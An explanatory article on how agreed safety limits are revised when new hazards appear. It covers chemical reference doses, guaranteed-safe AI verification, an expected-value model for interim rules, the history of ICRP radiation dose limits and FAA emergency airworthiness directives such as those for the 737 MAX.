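# Revising Agreed Safety Limits When New Hazards Are Discovered

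## How a safety limit is set and what new evidence does to it

A safety limit is an agreed boundary on an exposure, a behaviour or a risk that a person, product or system must not cross. Examples include a speed limit, the most pesticide a bag of flour may contain, and the largest radiation dose a hospital technician may receive in a year. Each limit is meant to protect against a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm. The people who set it are trying to keep down the risk, which is how likely and how severe that harm is. They can only use the evidence available at the time, and later evidence often reveals a hazard they missed or underrated. Somebody then has to decide whether to change the limit, how fast, and on how much proof. Tightening a limit means permitting less, and loosening it means permitting more. The event or finding that starts a revision is called its trigger.

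Regulators of radiation, aircraft, medicines, workplaces, water and food have long experience of revising safety limits when new hazards are discovered. The companies and legislators who write limits for AI systems have faced this problem more recently and have less evidence to work from.

### From a dose in rats to a number in a rule

Most limits combine evidence of harm with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, plus a margin for uncertainty. Chemical limits show this most clearly. *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a background paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, sets out the traditional calculation. Toxicologists give a chemical to animals at several doses and look for the highest dose that has no significant adverse effect. They divide that dose by a safety factor, usually 100. This is a factor of ten because humans may be more sensitive than the animals, multiplied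 by another ten because some humans are more sensitive than others. As an invented example, if the highest harmless dose in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If the only studies were short, dividing by another ten lowers the limit to 0.05.

EPA conceded that the original choice of tenfold safety factors looks rather arbitrary, though later data gave it some support. It also reported that risk assessors generally treat the resulting limit as a "soft" estimate that could be off by a factor of ten. A person may slightly exceed the limit without being harmed, or stay under it and still face some risk. According to FEMA, the US emergency management agency, EPA now prefers to start from a statistical model of the dose data, and it uses default factors of 10 or 3 where it lacks data on the particular chemical.

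Some hazards may have no harmless dose to start from. EPA's 1993 paper assumes that any exposure to a carcinogen carries some small probability of cancer. Experiments can then estimate the risk at each dose, but someone has to choose which dose to allow. Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks with two lines, a scheme that its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable, those below the lower line are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable.

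EPA likewise separates the scientists' estimate of the risk from the manager's decision, which also weighs benefits, costs and the available legal options. This matters when limits are revised, because a society can decide to tolerate less risk without learning anything new about the hazard.

### A mathematical version for AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes expressing these ingredients mathematically for AI systems, using an architecture with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, ideally decided through collective deliberation. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

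The phrase "relative to the world model" is an important qualification. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a real-world confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

The idea is still mostly a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it as one line of work and notes that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. Sceptics, including some who favour formal methods, doubt that anyone can write a sound and useful model of something like human psychology.

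The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, due to end in late 2027. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped plans to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the needed abilities. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million this freed into verification tools and made cybersecurity the first priority. She also judged it less likely that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". As AI takes over the proving, she argues, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which a newly discovered hazard upsets.

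### Three things a discovery can do

Sometimes a known harm is larger than estimated. Suppose a town sets a limit of 30 miles an hour outside a school after estimating how often a car at that speed kills a child it hits, and new crash data put the deaths at twice that rate. The town identified the right hazard but underestimated it, so the remedy is a lower limit. In the chemical example, a new study that finds harm at 50 milligrams and none at 5 would cut the limit from 0.5 to 0.05. The same arithmetic can raise a limit. If a limit of 0.05 rested on short studies, a good long-term study confirming that 50 milligrams is harmless would remove the extra factor of ten and raise the limit to 0.5.

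New evidence can also reveal a missing pathway to harm without changing the safety limit. For example, an engineer checks the boiler in a flat and certifies that carbon monoxide in the bedroom will stay below the safe level. Later, someone finds that fumes from the neighbour's boiler seep through the shared wall. The safe level is unchanged, but the certificate can no longer be relied on because the engineer considered only one of the two sources of gas. In the language of guaranteed safe AI, the specification stands and the old proof is still mathematically valid, but it rests on a model of the flat that leaves out the second boiler. Halving the permitted level would not stop the fumes, so the engineer has to add the second boiler to the model and check again.

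A good record of prediction is weak protection here. If the neighbour was away all winter, a model with one boiler in it would have predicted every reading correctly. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, makes the general point that nobody can infer safety from predictive accuracy alone. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the case of a self-driving car: a model can learn that poor visibility goes with collisions and still contain no representation of the conditions under which the car's safety claims hold. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) <br>

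proposes agents that keep refining their world model as they act and that can detect and correct departures from the specification, though the paper offers this as a vision with some early supporting results.

The third possibility is a kind of harm that nobody has limited. For example, a toy standard may restrict lead in paint and small parts that children could choke on. A toy could pass both tests and still be loud enough to damage a child's hearing. The existing limits would still be correct, and no guarantee would have failed, because none covered noise. The standard would need a new clause limiting noise, and the test laboratory would need a sound meter. A formal specification would also need two changes, because it is written in terms of a world model. If the model has no variable for loudness, somebody must add one before amending the specification to limit it.

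The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017) similarly separates uncertainty about input values, uncertainty about how to model something when experts disagree, and uncertainty about contributors to risk that the analysis leaves out. When analysts know what they have left out, NRC accepts a deliberately pessimistic calculation showing that the omission is too small to matter. For omissions that nobody has noticed, it relies on other methods, such as safety margins. A margin can therefore give some protection before anyone discovers the hazard, but only if it applies to the relevant quantity, since even a hundredfold margin on lead does not protect a child's hearing.

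### Acting now or waiting

The first evidence of a new hazard is seldom conclusive. It may be a cluster of illnesses or one worrying animal study, and a regulator can tighten the limit at once or wait for stronger evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this choice the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects comes slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm.

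A simple calculation helps. Suppose the hazard is real with probability p and, if real, does harm H each month. An interim rule would remove that harm at a cost of C a month, whether or not the hazard turns out to be real. Waiting costs pH a month on average and acting costs C, so the regulator should tighten when

pH > C.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real (p = 0.1), that tightening the limit would prevent £200 million of harm a month if it is (H = 200), and that tightening costs £12 million a month (C = 12), with illness and death converted to money at whatever value the regulator uses. Then pH is £20 million, which exceeds C, so tightening saves an expected £8 million a month. Tightening is worthwhile even though the hazard is probably not real and the rule will turn out to have been unnecessary in nine such cases out of ten.

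The break-even probability is C/H, or 6%. Experts who disagree about whether p is 10% or 40% do not need to resolve their disagreement, because both estimates are above 6% and lead to the same decision. If their estimates range from 2% to 20%, the calculation cannot determine the decision, because the range includes values on both sides of 6%. It also cannot determine who should bear the cost, which may fall on different people from the harm.

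A regulator can miss a hazard by leaving a limit loose when the danger is real, or raise a false alarm by tightening it when the danger is not real. With these figures, a month of missed hazard costs 188 more than acting would have, and a month of false alarm costs 12. A regulator who faces many decisions with stakes like these and never raises a false alarm is almost certainly missing hazards.

Irreversible harm lowers the probability needed to justify acting. If p drops to 0.05, pH falls to 10, which is less than the cost of the rule, so the regulator should wait. But if each month of harm also causes permanent injuries, valued at another 100 over the victims' lives, H rises to 300 and pH to 15, so the regulator should tighten the limit. The break-even probability falls from 6% to 4%. Officials can lift an interim rule the next month, but it can also do lasting damage. If it closes a factory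 permanently, that loss belongs in C.

If a rule removes only a fraction e of the harm, it is worth having only when epH > C. At the original figures, a rule that is half effective prevents an expected 10 of harm a month but costs 12, so it is not worth having. It would need to remove 60% of the harm to break even. This is why it matters to diagnose the discovery correctly. Lowering the carbon monoxide limit in the flat with the leaky wall would remove almost none of the harm, and everyone would still pay to comply.

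The hardest case is a rule that prevents the studies needed to assess the hazard. Suppose that studies would settle the question in six months if the product stays in use, and compare the costs over five years. If the regulator tightens the limit now but lets the studies continue, the rule costs 72 over the first six months. The 10% chance that the hazard proves real and the rule has to stay adds about 65, for a total of 137. Waiting for the studies costs 120 in expected harm plus the same 65, or 185. If the regulator bans the product and so ends the studies, nobody learns enough to lift the ban, which costs 720. A ban that stops the studies does worse than waiting if it lasts eleven months or more.

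The obvious fix is to exempt well-controlled studies from the rule. Another is to give others an incentive to produce the missing data. EPA noted that an extra safety factor for a poorly studied chemical does this and is also prudent. The extra factor tightens the limit, so a manufacturer that wants a looser one has a reason to pay for the study.

All of this assumes that the regulator can act this month. If the ordinary procedure takes two years, the delay loses an expected saving of 8 a month for 24 months, or 192 in total. A fast-track procedure reduces this loss by giving regulators a lawful way to change a limit while skipping or postponing the usual consultation. An interim protective default is a stricter rule that applies while researchers are still gathering evidence. The two are often used together, but each can be used without the other. Officials can use a fast track to make a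 permanent change with no commitment to review it, and legislators can write a protective default into the original rule years ahead, so that it takes effect on a trigger without any emergency power.

Skipping consultation also has a drawback, because the people who must comply with a rule often know things that officials do not, such as where the second boiler is. If haste produces a rule that is only half as effective, the expected saving of 8 a month becomes a loss of 2 a month, which continues until somebody reviews the rule.

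## Radiation dose limits, 1934 to today

The limit on radiation exposure at work has fallen at least fifteenfold since 1934. Scientists usually reviewed the evidence for years before recommending a change, and governments took several more years to put it into law. The main adviser to governments is the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body founded in 1928 at a congress of radiologists. Its recommendations are not binding, but most countries base their rules on them.

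The early limits are in roentgens, which measure how strongly X-rays or gamma rays ionise air. The modern unit, the sievert, measures the energy absorbed by the body, weighted by how much damage that type of radiation does. One rem is 10 millisieverts (mSv), and one roentgen of X-rays or gamma rays is roughly the same. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year. The yearly figures below assume 300 working days or 50 working weeks.

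| Date | Who recommended it | Limit for workers | Roughly, in mSv a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1934 | US advisory committee | 0.1 roentgen a day | 300 |
| July 1934 | International commission | 0.2 roentgen a day | 600 |
| 1949 | US advisory committee | 0.3 roentgen a week | 150 |
| 1950 | ICRP | 0.5 roentgen a week at the skin, about 0.3 in air | 150 |
| 1958 | ICRP | 5 rem for each year of age over 18, at most 3 rem in 13 weeks | 50 on average, up to 120 in one year |
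| 1977 | ICRP | 50 mSv a year | 50 |
| 1990 | ICRP | 100 mSv over five years, at most 50 in any one | 20 on average |

Historians disagree about the first line. The US committee printed the US figure in the National Bureau of Standards' *Radium Protection for Amounts up to 300 Milligrams*, issued on 17 March 1934, some months before the international meeting. The National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* dates the figure to 1936 and describes it as a reduction of the international one. The later date probably comes from the Bureau's *X-Ray Protection* (1936), in which the committee gave 0.1 roentgen a day as the "tolerance dose" for people operating high-voltage machines. The American and international figures were also closer than they look, because the two bodies measured the dose differently.

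### From a harmless dose to an accepted risk

A tolerance dose was meant to be harmless. The radiation injuries doctors knew about, such as burns and a fall in white blood cells, appear only above a certain dose, and doctors assumed that the body could repair anything less. The 1934 committee therefore relied on examining the workers. It wanted monthly blood counts for technicians, an investigation of working conditions if a low white-cell count was confirmed, and six weeks' holiday a year, spent outdoors as much as possible.

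The committee warned readers not to rely too heavily on its figures. Because it was not a permanent body, it left future revisions to the Bureau of Standards, which was to consult suitable committees first. In 1936 the committee added rules for X-ray machines above 225 kilovolts, though it admitted that it lacked detailed information in that range. It told users to expect frequent revisions and asked anyone with experimental results to send them in.

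Cancer and inherited damage do not fit the idea of a tolerance dose, because a larger dose makes them more likely but no more severe, and researchers could not identify a dose at which the chance falls to zero. In 1954, according to the National Academies, the US committee replaced "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" and adopted the linear no-threshold model, in which every extra unit of dose adds the same probability of harm, however small the total. The limit then had to rest on a decision about how much risk to accept, as with chemical carcinogens.

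This also meant that more kinds of evidence could trigger a revision. When doses below the limit were supposed to be harmless, the obvious reason to tighten it was evidence that they caused injury. Once the limit was based on an accepted risk, a higher estimate of the risk per sievert was enough, even if nobody could identify an injured worker.

Experiments during the wartime atomic bomb project broadly supported the old US limit, according to the US Army training text *Maximum Permissible Dose*, but the committee halved it in 1949. The reductions of the later 1950s came largely from concern about inherited damage, when nuclear power was expected to expose many more people to radiation.

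### The 1977 calculation

The ICRP first put numbers on these risks in 1977. Roger Clarke, who later chaired it, sets out the reasoning in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011). The ICRP estimated that a dose of one sievert gives a person a 1% chance of fatal cancer. As a benchmark it took industries with good safety records, in which hazards at work kill no more than one worker in 10,000 each year. Where employers applied a limit of 50 mSv, the average dose was only about 5 mSv, or 0.005 sieverts. The average worker's yearly dose therefore carried a risk of

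0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

Because the result of the 1977 calculation was within the benchmark, the ICRP recommended a limit of 50 mSv a year. The 1958 formula had allowed the same average, so the calculation gave a new justification for an existing level of protection.

The comparison was also between averages. A worker who received the full 50 mSv took on a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each year of work, five times the benchmark. The ICRP relied on a second rule to keep most workers well below the limit. Employers had to keep every dose "as low as reasonably achievable", taking account of cost, even when it was already under the limit.

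### What changed in the survivor study

Most of the evidence on cancer risk came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 1950, researchers have followed about 120,000 people there and compared the survivors' deaths with their estimated doses. None of the survivors wore a dosemeter, so researchers had to reconstruct each dose from where the person was, what stood between them and the explosion, and how much radiation the bomb released.

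In 1986 a joint US and Japanese group replaced the system that researchers had used since 1965 to estimate atomic bomb survivors' doses. The new system, DS86, gave a much lower neutron dose at Hiroshima, among other changes. The same number of cancers was now attributed to less radiation overall, so the estimated risk per unit of dose went up. The ICRP's *Statement from the 1987 Como Meeting* (1988) puts this increase at a factor of about 1.4.

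Longer follow-up raised the estimate again. With records up to 1985, researchers could make a more reliable estimate for survivors who had been under ten when the bombs fell. This and other changes in the analysis brought the total increase to a factor of about 2.

Most of the remaining increase came from a different method of projecting future cancers among the survivors. Many survivors were still alive, so estimates of lifetime risk had to include cancers that had not yet occurred. In 1977 the ICRP used an additive model, in which a given dose adds a fixed number of cancers a year regardless of the natural rate. In the alternative, a multiplicative model, the dose raises the natural rate by a fixed percentage.

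The additive and multiplicative models can agree in middle age and differ greatly later. Suppose that cancer naturally kills 1 in 1,000 people a year at age 50 and 10 in 1,000 at age 75, and that a certain dose adds 0.2 deaths per 1,000 at age 50. At 75, the additive model still predicts 0.2 extra deaths per 1,000, while the multiplicative model predicts a 20% increase, or 2 extra deaths per 1,000.

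By the late 1980s the survivors had developed enough solid tumours to favour the multiplicative model for those cancers. Leukaemia and bone cancer did not fit, because new cases had largely or completely stopped within 25 years of the bombs. In 1990 the ICRP estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert for the general population and 4% for workers, up from 1% for both in 1977. The recalculated doses account for a factor of only about 1.4 in that rise. The assumption about how risk continues into old age mattered more, and researchers could test it only by following the survivors as they aged.

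### Advice given while the evidence was unsettled

The ICRP had the recalculated doses when it met in Como, Italy, in September 1987, but it left the limits unchanged. The doubling applied to a population of all ages and would be smaller for workers, and the choice between the two models had not been settled. Major reviews, including one for the United Nations and one in the United States, were due within two years. The ICRP argued that, in the meantime, the rule on keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable would hold most of them far below the limits, so a decision could wait "without any serious consequences". It had already cut the main limit for the general public from 5 mSv a year to 1 mSv in 1985.

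For the average worker, who received around 5 mSv a year, this was a reasonable judgement. It was harder to defend for the few near the limit. Three more years at 50 mSv instead of 20 would give them an extra 90 mSv. At the 1990 risk estimate of 4% per sievert, that adds a 0.36% chance of fatal cancer, or about 1 in 280.

Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, the government's expert adviser, issued interim guidance before the end of 1987. Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, confirms that the board took the same survivor study fully into account. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1990), the board recommended keeping workers' doses below an average of 15 mSv a year over a number of years. A worker could therefore receive 30 mSv in one year and remain within the guidance if doses in other years were low enough. The figure is easy to mistake for a yearly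 maximum, and in Hansard (1987) an MP asks the government to consider replacing the legal maximum of 50 mSv with 15.

The board also advised that no single site should expose members of the public to more than 0.5 mSv a year. The government had already adopted that level as a target in 1986, according to Hansard (1991).

The guidance was an interim protective default without legal force. The Health and Safety Commission, which advised ministers on workplace rules, set up a working group that first met on 9 December 1987. In February 1988 the responsible minister told Parliament that he was content to await its advice (Hansard, 1988), and the 1985 regulations stayed in force. By April 1990 the commission had published proposals for consultation. Employers who wanted to act sooner could use the board's figure, which was slightly stricter than the one the ICRP chose three years after the guidance.

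### The 1990 calculation

For the 1990 limits, the ICRP started from the most exposed worker instead of the average one. It judged that a 1 in 100 chance of being killed by the job each year was clearly unacceptable, and that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that workers ordinarily accept. Dividing that by the new risk estimate gives a first approximation:

0.001 ÷ 0.04 = 0.025 sieverts, or 25 mSv a year.

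The same division with the 1977 estimate of 1% per sievert gives 100 mSv, twice the old limit of 50 mSv. A fourfold rise in the estimated risk reduced that result to 25 mSv, so by this test the old limit had become too high.

The simple division ignores the delay between a dose and a cancer, so the ICRP also calculated the risk over a whole career. A worker who receives 20 mSv a year for 47 years, from age 18 to 65, accumulates 0.94 sieverts. Multiplying by 0.04 gives a 3.8% lifetime chance of fatal cancer, and weighted allowances for non-fatal cancers and inherited harm raise the total to about 5%. This is close to the benchmark of 1 in 1,000 a year, which adds up to 4.7% over the same 47 years. At 50 mSv a year, the career dose is 2.35 sieverts and the chance of fatal cancer is 9.4%, twice the benchmark even without allowances for other harm.

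The 20 mSv limit looks less favourable when the extra risk is considered year by year. That risk rises with age and peaks in the late seventies. Even at 20 mSv a year, it passes 1 in 1,000 in the worker's early sixties. The ICRP had to decide whether a risk of death at 77 should count as much as the same risk at 50, which no survivor study could settle. *Justification of dose limits* (2022) attributes the changes in the limits over 90 years largely to new research but also to changing views of the ethical values involved.

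According to Clarke's account for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the drafting group proposed a limit of 20 mSv in any year, and the twelve members of the main commission split six to six. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured the proposal but would not use his casting vote. The members then agreed to average the dose over five years, which let them keep 50 mSv as the maximum for a single year.

In 2007 the ICRP lowered its combined estimate of harm to workers from 5.6% to 4.2% per sievert, partly because it now thought inherited damage much less likely, but it kept the 1990 limits. *Principles of Radiological Protection* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, explains that the system stayed in place because the overall estimate of risk was basically unchanged.

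### The delay before national law changed

A recommendation from the ICRP protects workers only if employers follow it or governments enforce it. The European Community put the 1977 recommendations into a directive in 1980, and Britain followed with regulations in 1985. The 1990 recommendations led to a European directive in 1996 and British regulations in 1999. Britain therefore took eight years to put the first set into law and nine years for the second. By the earlier arithmetic, a worker who received 50 mSv a year instead of 20 throughout those nine years took on an additional 1% chance of fatal cancer. The law allowed this, although interim guidance and the rule on reasonably achievable doses made it unlikely.

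The United States kept its limit of 50 mSv. When the ICRP published a better-informed limit in its 1990 recommendations, US regulators had just completed a long revision of their own rules. Agreeing on those rules had taken so much work that the regulators did not want to reopen them. NRC staff had recommended the ICRP's system at the time as the main basis for the revision, while warning that guidance proposed by the EPA would require a substantially different one. The NRC reopened the question in 2014 and dropped it in 2016.

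In 2009 the US delegation to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency asked what it had cost other countries to implement the ICRP's 1990 recommendations. The agency's radiation committee thought it would be more useful to describe the regulatory changes and the resources they required than to give a monetary figure. Besides changing the dose limit, the ICRP had revised the weights for different organs and had to recalculate how much of each radioactive substance a worker could take in. It also dropped a standard way of classifying working conditions and told managers to define controlled areas based on experience instead of a fixed fraction of the dose limit.

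The ICRP also had to correct some of its new advice. It had recommended that, once a worker declared a pregnancy, the dose at the surface of her abdomen should not exceed 2 mSv for the remaining months. The advice was unclear, and some people applied it too rigidly. The ICRP later restated the aim as making it unlikely that the fetus would receive more than about 1 mSv, and warned against unnecessary discrimination against pregnant women.

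French authorities objected to the 1990 draft partly because they thought its lower limit would discredit the old one and so frighten workers and the public.

### Cataracts and the study of nuclear workers

The lens of the eye has its own limit because radiation can cause cataracts. The ICRP set it at 300 mSv a year in 1977 and had reduced it to 150 by 1990, believing that cataracts occur only above a fairly high dose. Later studies found cataracts at lower doses, including among atomic bomb survivors and Chernobyl cleanup workers. In 2011 the ICRP lowered its estimate of the threshold to 0.5 grays. The gray measures absorbed energy, and one gray of X-rays or gamma rays corresponds to one sievert.

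A worker at the old limit of 150 mSv a year would reach the threshold of 0.5 grays in a little over three years. The ICRP cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no year above 50. A worker at the new limit would reach the threshold in 25 years, so a full career would still exceed it. The change mattered most to doctors who stand beside patients while guiding instruments by X-ray. The European Union adopted the new limit in a 2013 directive and gave its members until 2018 to apply it, while the NRC kept the old one.

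The bomb survivors received most of their dose at once, whereas workers receive theirs slowly. The ICRP had assumed that slow exposure is about half as dangerous per unit of dose. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) tests this more directly by pooling records of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. In an updated analysis published in the *BMJ* in 2023, Richardson and colleagues compared personal dosemeter readings with causes of death among 309,932 workers, followed for an average of about 35 years. Of the 103,553 deaths, 28,089 were from solid cancers.

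The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. A typical exposed worker had accumulated about 0.02 grays, which corresponds to an increase of about 1%. At doses below 0.1 grays, the estimated slope was steeper, at 112% per gray, but less certain (45% to 180%). These results give little support to the assumption that slow exposure is safer. The researchers did not have smoking histories for most workers, but leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly, so smoking is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

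A worker exposed at the limit of 20 mSv a year for a full career would receive 0.94 grays. At 52% per gray, that dose would raise the solid-cancer death rate by about half. If cancer would otherwise kill about a quarter of people, this means, by a rough calculation, about 10 extra deaths per 100 workers, compared with fewer than 4 in the ICRP's 1990 calculation. Few workers in the study received close to that dose, so the figure depends on extending the trend beyond most of the data. The ICRP began reviewing its whole system of protection in 2021 and still describes the 1990 limits as those in use today. The US government has been moving since 2025 to relax its radiation rules.

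## Emergency airworthiness directives for aircraft

Aviation regulators can impose a binding rule on every aircraft of one type within days of an accident, whereas new radiation limits took years to pass into national law. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this by issuing an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect, repair or modify an aircraft, or to fly it differently.

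Before a new type of aircraft enters service, the FAA approves its design and issues a type certificate. The approved design and the limitations in the flight manual act as the agreed safety limit. An airworthiness directive tightens that limit for aircraft already in service.

### The procedure, step by step

The process often starts with the manufacturer. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*, the holder of a type certificate must notify the agency when it learns of any failure, malfunction or defect in its products, and must develop a design change to correct an unsafe condition. An FAA review board decides whether the problem calls for a directive.

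The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) requires the agency to find, before issuing a directive, that an unsafe condition exists in a product and that it is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. The second finding distinguishes a design weakness, such as a bracket that cracks with age, from a fault in one aircraft, such as a tool left inside an engine. The FAA can make both findings without knowing what caused the unsafe condition.

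The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes three ways to issue a directive. The standard one is notice and comment, the usual US rulemaking procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues the final rule. If owners must finish the corrective work in less than 60 days, the FAA can adopt the rule at once and take comments afterwards. If owners must act immediately, the FAA issues an emergency directive.

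The FAA relies on the good cause exception to issue a directive without first proposing it. The exception lets a US agency omit notice and comment when it finds them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must state its reasons in the published rule.

The FAA sends an emergency directive straight to all known owners and operators of the affected aircraft, by fax, letter or other means. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains that an emergency directive binds only the people who receive it. The agency therefore publishes an identical rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, normally within 30 days. That rule binds everyone else from its effective date. The agency asks for comments when it publishes the rule and may amend it in response.

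An operator who ignores a directive commits a new violation with every flight. The directive still applies to a modified aircraft until the operator shows the FAA that the change removed the hazard. If the aircraft is far from a workshop, the FAA can permit a flight to one, but it can refuse if the flight would be too dangerous.

Anyone may propose a different way to comply with a directive, or a different deadline, and may use it once the responsible FAA manager approves. In 2002 two commenters asked the FAA to promise to approve any alternative at least as safe as the directive's method. The FAA kept a looser test, "an acceptable level of safety", so that it could also approve methods that were not strictly equivalent. The approval process lets the agency use what operators know about their aircraft, even though it did not consult them before issuing the directive.

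### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A fault in a single sensor could activate it.

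On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found that the aircraft had received false readings from one of its sensors. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the problem on 6 November, according to AINonline's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018), and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, nine days after the crash.

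The published version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), identifies the hazard correctly. One falsely high reading could produce repeated nose-down commands, which might make the aircraft hard to control and cause it to hit the ground. Yet the directive required no change to the aircraft, and gave airlines three days to add a procedure for uncommanded stabiliser movement to the flight manual. The FAA estimated the cost at one hour's work, or $85, for each of the 45 aircraft on the US register.

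The directive did not mention MCAS by name, and many pilots had never heard of it. Boeing had removed references to the software from their material, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing left the flight-control system unchanged, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. Roll Call (2019) reported the estimate a year later, when the House committee released the analysis. The FAA had also concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within ten seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

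The crash estimate depended heavily on the assumption that 99 crews in 100 would succeed. If one crew in 100 fails, 15 crashes imply roughly 1,500 dangerous sensor faults over the life of the fleet. The same faults would cause about 150 crashes if ten crews in 100 failed, and about 750 if half failed.

The estimate may also explain why the FAA did not ground the aircraft. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft is one for every 320 aircraft, or one per 9,600 aircraft-years if each aircraft flies for 30 years. Boeing had delivered only a few hundred by then. If the fleet numbered 300, it would fly about 100 aircraft-years in the next four months, so the chance of another crash in that time would be about 1%. An official who trusted those inputs could decide to keep the aircraft flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

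On 10 March 2019, 123 days after the directive, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. A second such crash in less than two years of service suggests that at least one input was badly wrong, although events with a 1% chance do happen. The House committee's report lists faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond among the main causes of the two crashes.

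The directive came quickly and addressed the right hazard, but it relied on a frightened crew to diagnose the fault within seconds. In the notation used earlier for interim rules, it removed only a fraction e of the harm. At $85 an aircraft, it was worth having even if e was small, but that did not make it sufficient. Under such a rule, expected harm of (1 − e)pH remains each month, and the regulator has to compare that with the cost of a stricter measure, in this case grounding the fleet.

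The FAA could have made that comparison in December. AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019), a summary by an aerospace engineers' society, reports that Stephen Dickson, who became the agency's administrator the following year, told the House committee that the FAA had believed the emergency directive was enough. The directive did not require the FAA to review that judgment. It described the new procedure as "interim action" but set no expiry date, and it committed the FAA only to considering another rule if a final remedy was found. The comment period closed on 22 January 2019, 47 days before the second crash.

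Consulting pilots before issuing the directive might have exposed the weak assumption, but it would have left crews without the procedure for longer. A better safeguard would have been a deadline for the FAA to justify letting the aircraft keep flying.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, by a separate emergency order. It then used the ordinary procedure for the permanent remedy. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) was a published proposal, open to comment like any other, and the final rule followed in November 2020. Before an aircraft could fly again, its operator had to:

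- install new flight-control and display software
- reroute the wiring to the stabiliser
- test the sensors
- adopt revised crew procedures
- complete a check flight

The grounding lasted 20 months. The consultation added to the airlines' losses but did not expose passengers to the hazard, because the aircraft stayed on the ground throughout.

### Two orders in November 2025

Regulators issued two large emergency orders within three weeks of each other in November 2025. One covered the Airbus A320 family, and the other covered the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an old three-engined jet that now carries only cargo. The table compares them with the 737 MAX directive.

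| Order | Time from event to order | Aircraft covered | Interim rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 7 November 2018 | 9 days | 45 in the US | New procedure in the flight manual within 3 days | Second crash after 123 days, then a 20-month grounding |
| MD-11, 8 November 2025 | 4 days | 109 in the US, 167 once the FAA added related models | No flight before an approved inspection and any repairs | First aircraft back in service on 10 May 2026 |
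| A320 family, 28 November 2025 | 29 days | About 6,000 worldwide needing work | Replace or modify a flight-control computer before the next flight | Updated rule in force since 22 July 2026 |

The A320 order followed an incident rather than a crash. On 30 October 2025, an A320 descended for several seconds without any command before the autopilot corrected it. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) identifies it as a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark. Airbus provisionally traced the problem to one version of the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Intense solar radiation could apparently corrupt the computer's data. In the worst case, the elevators might move sharply enough to break the airframe.

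Airbus sent an alert to airlines on 28 November. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its emergency order the same day, when the computer was still only a "possible contributing factor". Most of the 29 days since the incident were therefore spent finding a likely cause, and almost none on the legal procedure.

The remedy was to restore the computer's previous version. On newer aircraft this essentially meant reversing a recent software update, which took a few hours at most and could be done between flights, according to ch-aviation (2025). Some older aircraft needed new hardware. EASA allowed each aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

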